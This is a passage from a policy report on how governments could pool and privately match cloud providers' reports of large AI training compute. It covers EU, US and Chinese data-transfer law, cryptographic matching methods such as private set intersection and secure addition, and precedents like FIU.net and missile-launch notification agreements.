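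The ruling helps a compute agency less than it might seem to. The Court had already held in *Breyer* (2016) that a website visitor's internet address could be personal data for the site's operator if the operator had legal means of getting the visitor identified. An agency with the right to ask Germany for the name behind a code would probably be in the same position. It would have a stronger argument that the codes were not personal data in its hands if its powers were limited to telling two governments that their codes matched, leaving them to exchange the name.

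EU lawmakers are trying to write the ruling into the GDPR. According to European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it*, the European Commission's November 2025 proposal specified that data do not become personal for one organization just because a later recipient could identify the person. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member governments' own position on 21 October.

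Observers describe that position differently. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says it would keep the definition of personal data and add an Article 25a on coded data, in line with the Court's ruling. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which draws on the privacy group noyb, says it would narrow the definition, so that user IDs and internet addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR. The first account is closer to the proposed wording, while the second is a prediction of how companies would use it.

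The law has not changed yet. In late November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted that negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had adopted a position. EU leaders hope to finish by the end of 2027. A government designing a pool should assume that owners' names are still personal data even when replaced with codes.

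### Sending the Frankfurt report

The Frankfurt provider would first report to a German authority, but this reporting needs a law that does not exist yet. If Germany or the EU passed one, privacy law would allow the provider to include the personal data the new law required. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets would not block the report either, since it does not affect companies' legal duties to inform authorities.

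The German authority could forward the report only if the new law named the agency as a permitted recipient. Under section 203 of the German criminal code, an official who reveals a company's business secret without authorization can go to prison.

Article 78 of the AI Act is a possible model. It obliges authorities to keep confidential what they learn in enforcing the Act, including trade secrets. In the 2024 text, its fifth paragraph lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality arrangements with them. That paragraph does not mention international organizations, but a compute law could copy it and add the agency.

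A commentary on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78's apparent balance between secrecy and enforcement fails in practice, and proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. The amending regulation published by the Council of the EU (2026) in July confirms that EU privacy law still applies to personal data handled under the AI Act.

If the report names Korsvik's founder or an employee, the authority must also follow Chapter V of the GDPR, which covers transfers to international organizations as well as to countries outside the EU. It can do so in three ways.

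The simplest option for the sender is an *adequacy decision*, in which the European Commission finds that the recipient protects data about as well as the EU does. The Commission adopted its first for an international organization in July 2025, seven years after the GDPR took effect. It covered the European Patent Organisation, a long-established body with detailed privacy rules and its own supervisory board. A new compute agency would be unlikely to get such a decision in its first years.

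The authority could instead rely on safeguards agreed with the agency. These can be a binding agreement between public bodies, or a less formal arrangement that gives people enforceable rights and that a data-protection authority has approved. European securities regulators have used the less formal kind since 2019 to send personal data to regulators elsewhere. Such an arrangement is probably the most practical choice for a compute pool.

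Another exception covers transfers that are necessary for "important reasons of public interest" recognized in EU or national law. The preamble gives exchanges between tax authorities and between financial supervisors as examples. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, warned in 2018 guidelines against using the exception for large-scale, systematic transfers. Germany might use it to send a name urgently after a match, but not for every report.

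### When a foreign authority asks the provider directly

Under some designs, such as the Centre for Future Generations' registry, companies would report directly to the international body. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes this riskier. Article 32 (official text on EUR-Lex) requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with EU or national law. This protects company information that the GDPR doesn't cover.

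If an American authority orders the Frankfurt provider to hand over records of Korsvik's use, the order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement with the EU or Germany. Without one, and if complying could break EU or German law, the provider may hand over the data only if the American legal system meets these conditions:

- The authority must give reasons, show that the order is proportionate and make it specific, for example by linking it to particular suspects.
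- A court must be able to review the provider's objections.
- That court must have the power to consider the provider's interests under EU or national law.

A demand for reports on every large customer, suspected or not, would have trouble meeting the first condition. Even when a demand meets the conditions, the provider must send as little data as it can. It must also tell Korsvik before sending the data, unless the demand is for law enforcement and a warning would undermine the enforcement.

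The provider can ask a national authority for an opinion, and may refuse the data request if it gets no answer within a month. The provider must ask if it thinks the data could affect national security or defense. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that handles questions about the Data Act, treats an opinion on security as binding and an opinion on the other conditions as advisory in its guidance, *International governmental access to data*.

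Article 32 is less clear about an international agency. Its general duty to block access covers "international and third-country governmental access", but its detailed conditions mention only courts and authorities of non-EU countries. A provider that received a demand from the agency would therefore have to prevent unlawful access without a procedure for deciding whether the access was lawful. It is also debatable whether the drafters meant to cover a provider's own billing records. Sending the report through the German authority avoids both problems because Article 32 binds only providers.

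The pending EU reform would also strengthen trade-secret protection. The Council wants a data holder to disclose secrets only after it and the user have taken the necessary confidentiality measures, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. This concerns sharing between a holder and a user, so it would have little effect on a statutory report to an authority.

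### American law

The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer storage or processing to the public from volunteering customer records to an American government body. It does not bar them from giving the same records to almost anyone else, as long as the records exclude the content of communications. As the Act is worded, a cloud company could send Korsvik's usage figures to an international agency more easily than to the US government. But contracts with customers would usually prevent this, and a voluntary scheme would miss any provider that chose to stay out, so Congress would do better to create a clear reporting duty.

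Once the government had the reports, the Trade Secrets Act would apply. The Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information unless the law authorizes the disclosure. The penalty is up to a year in prison and the loss of the job. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation can authorize disclosure only if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. An executive order promising reports to foreign partners would therefore be a weak legal basis for disclosure by itself.

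The CLOUD Act of 2018 confirms that American providers must produce data they control even when the data are stored abroad, so a US court could order Amazon to hand over records from Frankfurt. The Act also allows agreements under which foreign governments can send orders directly to American providers, and Britain and Australia have such agreements. But these agreements are for investigating serious crimes, and each order must identify a specific person, account or device, so they provide no basis for sending routine reports on law-abiding customers.

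European customers may still distrust American providers because of laws like this. Heim and colleagues worry that oversight through cloud providers could make it harder for American companies to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. The companies therefore have a commercial reason to want strict limits on what the US government can learn about their foreign customers.

The Justice Department's 2025 rule on bulk sensitive data bans or restricts transactions that give China, Russia and four other countries access to large collections of Americans' personal data. A pool with data on 650 people would be far below the rule's thresholds, which are 100,000 people for ordinary identifiers, such as names linked to account details, and 10,000 for financial data. The rule also exempts official US government business and certain transactions that federal law or an international agreement authorizes.

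### Sending the Guiyang report

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 prohibits anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, from the same year, applies the same rule to personal data. A company that breaks Article 36 can be fined up to five million yuan (about $700,000) and ordered to suspend its business.

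The laws do not settle whether a compute agency would count as a "foreign law-enforcement body". It might not, particularly if China were a member and the agency could not punish anyone. The Guiyang provider would surely ask for approval anyway rather than risk its license.

Other rules apply no matter who receives the data. In China, a company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before exporting *important data*, which is information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. Since March 2024, companies have had to treat data as important for this purpose only if an authority has notified them that it is or has publicly designated it as such. A record of who is using 15,300 advanced chips in Guiyang seems a likely candidate for such a designation.

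The assessment normally takes up to 45 working days (nine weeks) after the regulator accepts the application, and difficult cases can take longer. After nine weeks, Korsvik's 90-day run would be more than two-thirds finished. But one approval can cover repeated transfers for three years, so a provider could apply before it had anything to report.

Personal data about the people named in the report would be less of an obstacle. Most companies can export ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year without an assessment. This exemption does not cover sensitive data, such as bank-account numbers, or operators of critical infrastructure, which may include the largest cloud companies.

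Article 36 of the Data Security Law would not prevent the Chinese government from sending the report itself, because the article stops companies from bypassing the government. But state bodies need a security assessment before they send personal data abroad. Officials could also classify the figures as state secrets, which can cover science, technology and the economy. Anyone who then shared the figures without approval could face a long prison term.

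| Step | Report from Frankfurt | Report from Guiyang |
|---|---|---|
| Provider to its own government | New German or EU reporting duty | New Chinese reporting duty |
| Government to agency, company figures | Law or treaty that releases officials from secrecy | Government decision, plus approval under secrets law if the figures are classified |
| Government to agency, names of people | Safeguards under Chapter V of the GDPR | Security assessment or the terms of a treaty |
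| Provider directly to agency | Uncertain under Article 32 of the Data Act; Chapter V for names | Official approval if the agency counts as foreign law enforcement; export assessment for important data |

China sends sensitive records abroad when it chooses to. It files annual declarations with the OPCW, and since 2018 it has sent foreigners' bank-account data to other tax authorities under the Common Reporting Standard. The Personal Information Protection Law lets data exporters follow the terms of a treaty that China has joined. A treaty would therefore remove most of China's legal obstacles, but the government would still decide which figures were secret.

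### What the bank-transfer agreement fixed

A treaty between the EU and the agency would take precedence over ordinary EU legislation, including the GDPR and the Data Act. It could oblige governments to send the reports, define the public interest that the reports serve, and release officials from their duty of secrecy. But it could not override the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The EU and the United States have already faced this problem with bank transfers. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained records from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. Newspapers revealed the program in 2006. SWIFT later stopped storing messages about transfers within Europe on servers in the United States, so from 2010 the Treasury needed an agreement with the EU to get them.

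The European Parliament rejected the first version of the agreement to send SWIFT's data to the US Treasury in February 2010, by 378 votes to 196, and approved a revised one in July. The revised agreement requires Europol, the EU's police agency, to check that each American request is narrow enough before SWIFT sends the data. EU representatives in Washington can block individual searches. The Treasury must delete data it has not used within five years.

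The checks worked poorly at first. Europol's privacy supervisors reported in 2011 that the written requests were too vague for anyone to verify, and that Europol had relied partly on spoken explanations to approve them. In 2013, after press reports that American spies had tapped SWIFT directly, the Parliament called for suspending the agreement. The Commission found no proof of a breach and kept the agreement in force.

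The Treasury may search the data only for people it already has reason to connect with terrorism. This safeguard would defeat the purpose of a compute pool, as would Egmont's rules on requests. A compute treaty would have to permit routine comparison of all reports, and make up for the weaker protection by keeping the reports short and mostly free of personal data.

### A database without a treaty behind it

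The World Anti-Doping Agency, by contrast, is a private foundation under Swiss law, based in Montreal. It runs a database of athletes' test results, medical exemptions and daily whereabouts. In 2008 and 2009, European privacy regulators questioned whether athletes could freely consent to this when refusal might end their careers.

It was also unclear whether European bodies could rely on the EU's adequacy decision for Canada, which covered only organizations under Canada's commercial privacy law. Canada's parliament resolved this in 2015 by adding the World Anti-Doping Agency to the law by name. A year later, the EU listed the fight against doping in the GDPR's preamble as an example of an important public interest.

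A compute agency could get similar help from its host country, and would be wise to arrange it before the first report arrived. But legal compliance did not keep the athletes' data safe. In 2016 hackers entered the database through an account created for the Rio Olympics and published athletes' medical exemptions. The United States later charged seven Russian military intelligence officers, including the four men the Dutch had caught beside the OPCW, over this and other attacks.

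### What courts could still strike down

In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled on privacy grounds that the EU could not conclude a draft agreement with Canada on airline passengers' data. Some of the data fields were too vague, and Canada could have kept records on all passengers for years after they left, even with no sign that they were dangerous.

Provider reports would intrude far less on privacy because they concern a few hundred people, mostly in their working roles, rather than millions of travelers. The Court would still expect a precise list of fields, a deletion date and independent supervision. Governments can ask the Court for an opinion before they conclude a treaty, as the European Parliament did with the passenger agreement, but that opinion took about two and a half years.

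Calling the pool a national-security measure would not exempt EU governments from review by the EU's Court of Justice. In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court held that EU privacy law applied when Britain ordered telecom companies to give customer data to its intelligence services. A court would probably treat an order to cloud companies the same way.

In a 2020 case about requests for tax information between EU countries, the Court ruled that a company ordered to hand over information must be able to challenge the order before a judge. A reporting law should give the Frankfurt provider that right, and preferably give it to Korsvik too.

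American courts would probably accept a duty to report, since in 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks report large cash transactions. Sharing the reports afterward is legally riskier, because the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe a company compensation if it promises to keep a trade secret confidential and then reveals it. Congress could avoid most such claims by stating in the law, before any provider files a report, that the reports will go to the international agency.

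## Can records be matched across borders without disclosing them?

Countries would have fewer legal and political objections to pooling if they could compare their reports without showing them to one another. Authorities need to find customers who appear in several countries' reports and learn whether such a customer's combined compute passes a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP, but each country could in principle keep the rest of its data to itself.

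Financial intelligence units have a similar problem. In *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence*, Li, Ranbaduge and Ng (2024) ask how two units, each with a list of suspicious people and companies, could share only the names on both lists. They rank this as easier than the field's two other basic problems, which are tracing a pattern of payments through several institutions and training detection software on records that nobody is allowed to combine. A compute pool needs to do little more than match lists in this way.

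### Why coded names protect so little

A *hash function* turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, and running the calculation backwards is impractical. Norway and Japan could hash the names of their large compute customers, swap the results and look for numbers that occur on both lists.

But Japan can identify companies without reversing the hashes. It can hash every company name it can think of and check which results are on Norway's list, a method called a dictionary attack. Switching to Legal Entity Identifiers makes the attack easier, because the 3.1 million active ones are in a public database and a laptop can hash them all in seconds. Japan hardly needs the database, though, because 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million in rent on the earlier assumptions, and a list of the companies likely to spend that much on training would fit on a few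 pages.

A *keyed hash* mixes a secret key into the calculation, so people without the key cannot test guesses. Norway and Japan must use the same key for their results to match, so each can still test guesses about the other's customers.

The members could instead share a key and send the coded lists to an agency that does not have it. If a code from Norway matched one from Japan, the agency would tell both countries. This is cheap and simple, and a small pool could start with it. But if a member gave the key to someone at the agency, or someone at the agency gave the lists to a member, the recipient could identify every country's customers.

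### Finding the customer on both lists

*Private set intersection* lets two parties find the entries that appear on both their lists without needing a common key. One version works because raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result in either order.

Suppose Norway and Japan each have three large customers. An agreed hash function turns each customer's identifier into a starting number. Norway raises its numbers to a secret power, and Japan uses a different secret power. They keep only the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime number. In this example the prime is 23, Norway's power is 3 and Japan's is 5:

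| List | Customer | Starting number | After the owner's secret power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Korsvik | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Norway | Aldermoor | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Norway | Tindra | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Japan | Korsvik | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Japan | Hoshino | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Japan | Kitamori | 3 | 13 | 12 |

The exchange has four steps:

1. Norway sends Japan 18, 16 and 8.
2. Japan raises these to its own power and returns 3, 6 and 16 in the same order.
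3. Japan sends Norway 12, 2 and 13, which Norway raises to its own power to get 3, 8 and 12.
4. Norway compares the two sets of results and finds a 3 in both. It knows that the 3 on its own list is Korsvik.

Norway now knows that Korsvik is also a customer in Japan, but it cannot name Japan's other customers. Japan does not know about the match yet, but will be able to find it if Norway sends back 3, 8 and 12 in order. A compute treaty should require this reply, because otherwise a government could discover that its national AI company was training abroad and keep quiet.

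With a prime as small as 23, anyone could find the secret powers by trial and error. Real systems use far larger numbers, or an equivalent calculation on an elliptic curve. In either case, no known method can practically recover the powers on today's computers.

Each country also learns how long the other's list is, so a rival could learn how many companies in Japan train large models. Countries could hide the length by adding dummy entries until every list had, say, 50. Ten members would make 45 pairs of countries to compare, but with about 130 reports a year, an ordinary computer could compare them all in seconds.

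Guessing is a bigger problem than cost. Japan can no longer test guesses by itself, because it does not know Norway's secret power, but it can put them on its own list. It could replace 47 dummies with 47 foreign AI developers, and the result would show which of them rent chips in Norway. In six monthly runs it could check about 280 developers. The small number of frontier developers makes secrecy harder to keep, although Heim and colleagues count it as an advantage because regulation then burdens few companies.

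### Adding the totals without revealing them

Matching alone would also expose the 29 innocent customers in the earlier example with a filing threshold of 10^25. Authorities could protect most of them by revealing a match only if the customer's total was above the run threshold.

*Secure addition* lets countries calculate a total that none of them can break down. Suppose Norway, Japan and Canada each hold a report of 4 × 10^25 FLOP on Korsvik, which they write as 40 units of 10^24. Each country splits its 40 into three random-looking numbers whose sum ends in 040. It keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

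| Country that splits its figure | Piece for Norway | Piece for Japan | Piece for Canada | Sum | Last three digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 512 | 871 | 657 | 2,040 | 040 |
| Japan | 128 | 305 | 607 | 1,040 | 040 |
| Canada | 764 | 219 | 57 | 1,040 | 040 |
| **Last three digits of each column's total** | **404** | **395** | **321** | **1,120** | **120** |

Norway adds the pieces it holds, gets 1,404, and keeps only the last three digits, 404. Japan has 395 and Canada 321. When they add these subtotals, the last three digits are 120, so Korsvik used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. No country has seen another's figure. But Norway can subtract its own 40 and conclude that the other two supplied 80 between them. If only two countries took part, each could work out the other's figure from the total.

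The countries can therefore leave the subtotals uncombined and use a longer protocol to check whether the hidden total exceeds the run threshold of 100 units. They exchange more random-looking numbers and at the end reveal only the answer, yes or no. Norway then learns that Japan and Canada together reported more than 60 units, but not how much more.

No one has to name Korsvik beforehand. A larger calculation of the same kind can split the identifiers into pieces as well, compare every report with every other, add up those with matching identifiers, and reveal only the customers whose totals are above the threshold. For 130 reports, that takes about 8,400 comparisons.

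Secret calculations of this kind have worked outside the laboratory since at least 2008, when about 1,200 Danish farmers bid for contracts to grow sugar beet. Three organizations jointly computed the market price without any of them seeing a farmer's bids. The computation took about half an hour.

An alternative is *homomorphic encryption*, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Each country would encrypt its figure, and an agency would add the encrypted figures and have only the total decrypted. Li and colleagues distinguish partially homomorphic schemes, which can either add or multiply, from fully homomorphic ones, which can do both without limit. A partially homomorphic scheme that can add is enough to total the countries' compute. But anyone with the whole decryption key could decrypt the individual figures, so the members should split the key among themselves.

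### How a yes-or-no answer leaks

A single answer gives away little, but a country that can ask repeatedly and change its own figure can work out what the others reported. Suppose Norway wants to know how much Korsvik used in Japan and Canada together, which is 80 units. It enters invented figures for its own share and watches when the answer changes:

| Figure Norway enters | 50 | 25 | 12 | 18 | 21 | 19 | 20 |
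|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the total above 100? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The answer is yes when Norway reports 21 and no when it reports 20, so the others must have reported a total of 80. If Norway can change the threshold instead, it can learn this total without falsifying its figure.

Honest use leaks some information too. If the countries do the calculation every week during a long training run, the date the answer changes to yes shows roughly how fast Korsvik is using chips. A pool could limit both kinds of leak by fixing the threshold in the software, doing the calculation on set dates and requiring members to give a reason for changing a figure. Monthly calculations would leak less than weekly ones, but might reveal a split training run several weeks late.

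Statisticians often protect answers by adding random noise, a method called differential privacy. Li and colleagues include it in their survey because it gives people plausible deniability. The method suits statistics about millions of bank customers better than a question about one developer. Noise large enough to hide a contribution of 40 units would make the answer unreliable if the total were anywhere near 100.

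### Letting a sealed chip do the comparison

Authorities could also send their encrypted lists to a computer with a trusted execution environment, the sealed area within a chip mentioned earlier. The chip would decrypt the lists inside the sealed area, compare and add up the reports, and release only the matches above the threshold. Before sending anything, each authority would check a signed statement from the chip confirming that it was running the agreed program. The messaging service Signal uses such hardware to find out which of a user's contacts also have Signal, without letting its staff see the user's address book.

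A sealed chip works almost as fast as an ordinary one, and programmers can easily add rules for misspelled names or resellers. But every country has to trust the manufacturer, because the manufacturer's key authenticates the signed statement. The main suppliers, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are American. China might reasonably suspect that an American agency could obtain a key or had a hidden weakness built in, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the "severe security challenges" of relying on security features built into AI chips.

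The country that hosts the machine also needs watching. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires attaching a device to the computer's memory, and the manufacturers do not promise protection against such physical tampering. For other verification work, Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both sides can physically guard. A matching computer would be easier to guard because it could be a single machine in a locked room.

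Sealed hardware makes the most sense for large or complicated jobs. A pool with 130 reports is small enough to use the slower cryptographic methods, which do not depend on a chipmaker. It could also split the data into pieces, as in secure addition, and process them on machines from different manufacturers, so that breaking into one machine would reveal nothing.

### How European financial intelligence units do it

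The EU's financial intelligence units already match coded records across borders. Their network, FIU.net, began operating in 2002 and by 2025 connected the units of all 27 member states and Norway, as well as Europol, according to Global Government Fintech's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025). Iceland and Liechtenstein were due to join.

The name of the matching software, Ma3tch, stands for "autonomous anonymous analysis". FIU.net staff developed the software, and one of them, Kroon, introduced it in a 2013 paper, *Ma3tch*. *Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations* (Geelhoed and Hoving, 2021) explains how the software works. A unit selects records, such as the names and birth dates of people it is looking into, which the software converts into a *filter*. The unit sends the filter to the partners it chooses, and each partner checks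 its own records against it. The partner learns only which of its own records are probably also in the sender's database. Somebody who intercepts the filter cannot reconstruct the names.

Li and colleagues describe a common type of filter, the Bloom filter, which is like a long row of switches. For each name on the list, several hash functions determine which few switches to turn on. To test a name, the recipient checks whether all of its switches are on. A name on the list always passes, but a name that isn't on the list occasionally passes too, because other entries have turned on the same switches. Ma3tch is deliberately inaccurate in a similar way, so a match is only a strong hint, and the recipient has to follow it up with an ordinary request.

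This solves the difficulty Norway had under Egmont's rules. Normally an investigator who does not know where a suspect has been active must send the name to many countries, most of which do not need to know that the person is under investigation. With a filter, only a country that already has the name learns anything.

*fintracer and friends* (2023), a blog post on software for detecting financial crime, classes Ma3tch as a form of private set intersection. Ma3tch has the same purpose, but unlike in the exchange between Norway and Japan, the recipient does the matching alone and the sender is not told about a match. In the design Geelhoed and Hoving describe, nothing in the filter itself seems to stop a recipient from adding guesses to its own database and testing those too.

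The deliberate inaccuracy protects bank customers better than AI developers. Suppose a Norwegian filter contains 30 compute customers, and 1% of other names match by coincidence. If Japan tests all 3.1 million active Legal Entity Identifiers, it gets about 31,000 false matches, which hide the 30 real ones well. If it tests only 300 likely AI developers, including those 30, it gets the 30 real matches and about three false ones. A compute pool that copied Ma3tch would therefore need strict limits on what its members may test.

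Tax and criminal investigators outside the financial intelligence units also use Ma3tch, in a separate system called FCInet. It grew out of a 2015 OECD meeting of tax-crime investigators in Amsterdam, according to FCInet's *Join forces internationally*. Dutch, Belgian and British agencies took part in the pilot. Geelhoed and Hoving advised against regularly exchanging filters between tax offices and criminal investigators, because the law restricts the use of each group's data for the other's purposes. FCInet therefore runs two separate networks. A compute pool would need a similar separation if some members wanted to use matches for export controls and others only for AI safety.

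### Who may run the network?

FIU.net faced a serious legal problem even though its data was encoded. Europol took over the network's technical administration in 2016, and on 19 December 2019 the EU's data-protection supervisor, the EDPS, banned Europol from continuing that work.

Europol's rules limit the kinds of people whose data it may process. It could have processed data on people involved in suspicious transactions only if they counted as suspects, but financial intelligence units work before any criminal investigation begins. A board of national privacy regulators concluded that nothing could ensure Europol had the legal authority to handle all the data on FIU.net. The supervisor suspended the ban for a year so that another host could take over, and the European Commission has hosted the network since 2021.

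The dispute was over Europol's mandate, not a leak or a software fault. A compute treaty should therefore name the operator and authorize it to carry the data, even if it cannot read them. Leaving out people's names would reduce the risk, but the operator would still need authority to carry confidential company data.

The European Commission launched a new version of FIU.net in February 2025 and must hand it over to AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, by July 2027. The EU's *Article 30 Protected channels of communication* (2024) requires member states to let their financial intelligence units match data on a "hit/no-hit" basis. The network must be able to produce a written record of all processing, and AMLA may suspend a unit whose access endangers security, including when the unit's independence is in doubt. Similar records would help a compute pool catch a member that repeatedly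 tested guesses about other members' records.

### Trials with invented and real data

Project Aurora, which the Bank for International Settlements published in 2023, tested whether privacy technology would help banks find money laundering. The researchers generated artificial customers and payments, hid laundering schemes among them and compared banks working alone with banks that analyzed protected data together, within one country and across borders. Joint analysis found up to three times as many schemes and cut false alarms by up to 80%.

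Those figures are the best results, and the artificial criminals behaved as the designers had imagined. The figures are also a poor guide to how well a compute pool would work, because Aurora looked for suspicious patterns among large numbers of payments, whereas a compute pool would mostly look for the same identifier in a few dozen reports. Aurora does support the view that analysts can learn from protected data much of what they would learn from the originals.

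In 2025 SWIFT reported on trials with 13 banks. In one, the banks used privacy technology to check intelligence about suspicious accounts in real time, which is close to what compute authorities would want. In another, they trained fraud-detection software together without pooling their data. The software caught twice as many known frauds as a version trained on one bank's data, but the test used ten million artificial transactions.

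The Dutch research organization TNO has worked with two banks, Rabobank and ABN AMRO. According to TNO's *Money laundering detection can be improved by privacy-proof collaboration*, the banks analyze sensitive data together without sharing them, using calculations related to secure addition. The Egmont Group's matching pilots may be more relevant because they involve national authorities around the world, but their error rates are not public.

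None of these projects compared cloud providers' reports. The cryptography would transfer most easily, since private set intersection works on any list of identifiers. It is much less certain that governments would submit truthful lists.

### Misspelled names and false reports

Private matching works best when the same customer has exactly the same identifier everywhere. A hash turns "Korsvik AS" and "Korsvik A.I. AS" into completely different numbers. Li and colleagues describe a workaround that divides each name into overlapping pairs of letters and puts the pairs into a Bloom filter. Software can then estimate how similar two names are without access to either.

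Private matching is only as accurate as its comparison of letters. A standard measure, the Dice score, is twice the number of adjacent letter pairs that two names share, divided by the total number of pairs in both. "Korsvik" and "Korusuviku", the same name converted from Japanese script, have 15 pairs in total and share four, so they score 0.53. "Korsvik" and "Dorvik", an unrelated company, have 11 and share three, so they score 0.55. An analyst who could see the names might notice the mistake, but software working on coded names would rank the wrong company higher. Exact identifiers for the parent company are therefore even more important in a private system than in an ordinary database.

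Errors and lies are also harder to spot when nobody can read the entries. If Norway leaves Korsvik off its list, or enters 4 units instead of 40, the cryptography will run normally and produce the wrong answer. Stronger protocols can prove that each country followed the steps correctly, but not that the data it entered was accurate.

Providers could digitally sign their reports, and the software could accept only signed entries. A government could not then invent a customer to test a guess, or change the amount of compute, unless a provider cooperated. Signatures would not reveal that a government had withheld a report. To detect that, each provider could send the agency a hash of every report, combined with a long random number so that nobody could work out the contents by guessing. The agency could count the hashes and see whether a country had entered fewer reports than its providers filed.

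Auditors could later visit a national authority, choose some fingerprints at random and ask to see the reports behind them. The authority would be showing a few records to outsiders, but in its own country and after the records had lost much of their commercial value. The audit would still miss a provider that never filed a report.

### Opening the file

Once Norway, Japan and Canada know that Korsvik's total is above the threshold, they need the underlying records to find out whether it trained one large model or several smaller ones. Private matching reduces the number of files that authorities have to open, but they still have to open those of companies whose totals are above the threshold.

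EU law gives the country that owns the data some control over this step. *Article 40 Conduct of joint analyses* (2024) covers cases that units investigate together. If AMLA's staff find a match, AMLA may share the underlying information only as far as the unit that supplied it has agreed. A unit that declines to join an investigation must give its reasons in writing within five days. In a compute pool, a government with the same freedom could block an inquiry into a company it favors.

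A treaty could prevent this by listing a few facts that every member must hand over after a confirmed match, such as the customer's name, the dates and the amount of compute, and leaving more sensitive records to the consent rule. Members should also settle the format in advance, because Korsvik's run would take 90 days and agreeing on a format can take years. FIU.net is more than 20 years old, but AMLA finalized a common set of templates for exchanges between the units only in July 2026 (AMLA, 2026). Some of the technical requirements will not apply until July 2028.

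## Should large training runs be notified before they start?

By the time Norway, Japan and Canada open their files on Korsvik, its training run may be nearly over. Korsvik uses 15,300 chips in each country for 90 days. As calculated earlier, a provider's first report could arrive as late as day 38. The run passes 10^26 FLOP on day 75. If providers reported only when a rental ended, the authorities might not hear about the run until 15 days after it finished.

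A late report can still help an authority punish a developer or decide how closely to test the finished model. But it comes too late for inspectors to install power meters before training starts, or for officials to ask for better safety tests while the model is still being planned. Once the model exists, the developer can copy or publish it.

Delay also costs more once the chips are running. At two dollars per chip-hour, Korsvik pays about $2.2 million a day, so a week's wait for an inspector would cost it about $15 million. Waiting a week before it signs the rental contracts would cost far less.

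### What governments announce before a missile launch

Nuclear powers already give advance notice of test launches, because a rival could mistake a test for an attack. In January 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crew.

The oldest agreement devoted to advance notice of missile launches dates from May 1988. The U.S. Department of State's text of the *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* requires the United States and the Soviet Union to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, giving the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. The notice stays valid for four days, and the launching country need not report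 a cancellation or postponement within that time.

The messages pass between Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, where translators and experts handle notices under many arms agreements. Each side can keep some details vague. For a submarine launch, it may name only a sea or a quarter of an ocean, and it decides how large an impact area to announce. The agreement gives the other country no right to object to a launch.

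The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 extended the practice to many more countries and to rockets that carry satellites. Its members promise to announce the type of rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the direction of flight. They exchange this information through Austria, the Code's contact point. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) gives the membership as 145 states in one passage and 154 in another. The lower figure is more likely, since the Code had 143 members a few years ago. India is a member, but China, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Israel are not.

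Since 2005, an agreement between India and Pakistan has required each country to give the other at least 72 hours' notice before a five-day window in which it plans to test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. China and Russia signed an agreement on launch notices in 2009 and extended it for ten years in 2020.

### How well the agreements have worked

The US-Russian agreement has the best record. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruptions since 1988, although most information about compliance is confidential. After Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, its deputy foreign minister said Russia would keep sending launch notices, according to China Daily. In November 2024, Russia warned the United States before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. The Kremlin said the warning came about 30 minutes before the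 launch. The 1988 agreement probably does not cover the Oreshnik, which the Pentagon classes as an intermediate-range missile.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, but the 1988 agreement has no end date, and either country must give 12 months' written notice to leave it. Alberque and colleagues conclude that both countries still comply with the 1988 agreement, because neither has accused the other of stopping. This is indirect evidence, but each country can see the other's launches and would have reason to complain about a missing notice.

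Other countries have missed more notices. Russia began sending them under the Hague Code in 2004 and suspended them in 2008, partly because the United States was not complying. The United States started in 2010. Indian and Pakistani officials have each complained that the other country failed to announce some tests. Their agreement does not cover cruise missiles. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile more than 100 kilometers into Pakistan. It did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the accident only two days later.

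The United States and Russia never carried out a more ambitious plan. In June 2000 they agreed to open a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work around the clock. The staff would share what each country's warning systems detected, including launches by other countries. The two governments argued about funding, liability, taxes and American missile defenses, and abandoned the plan after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

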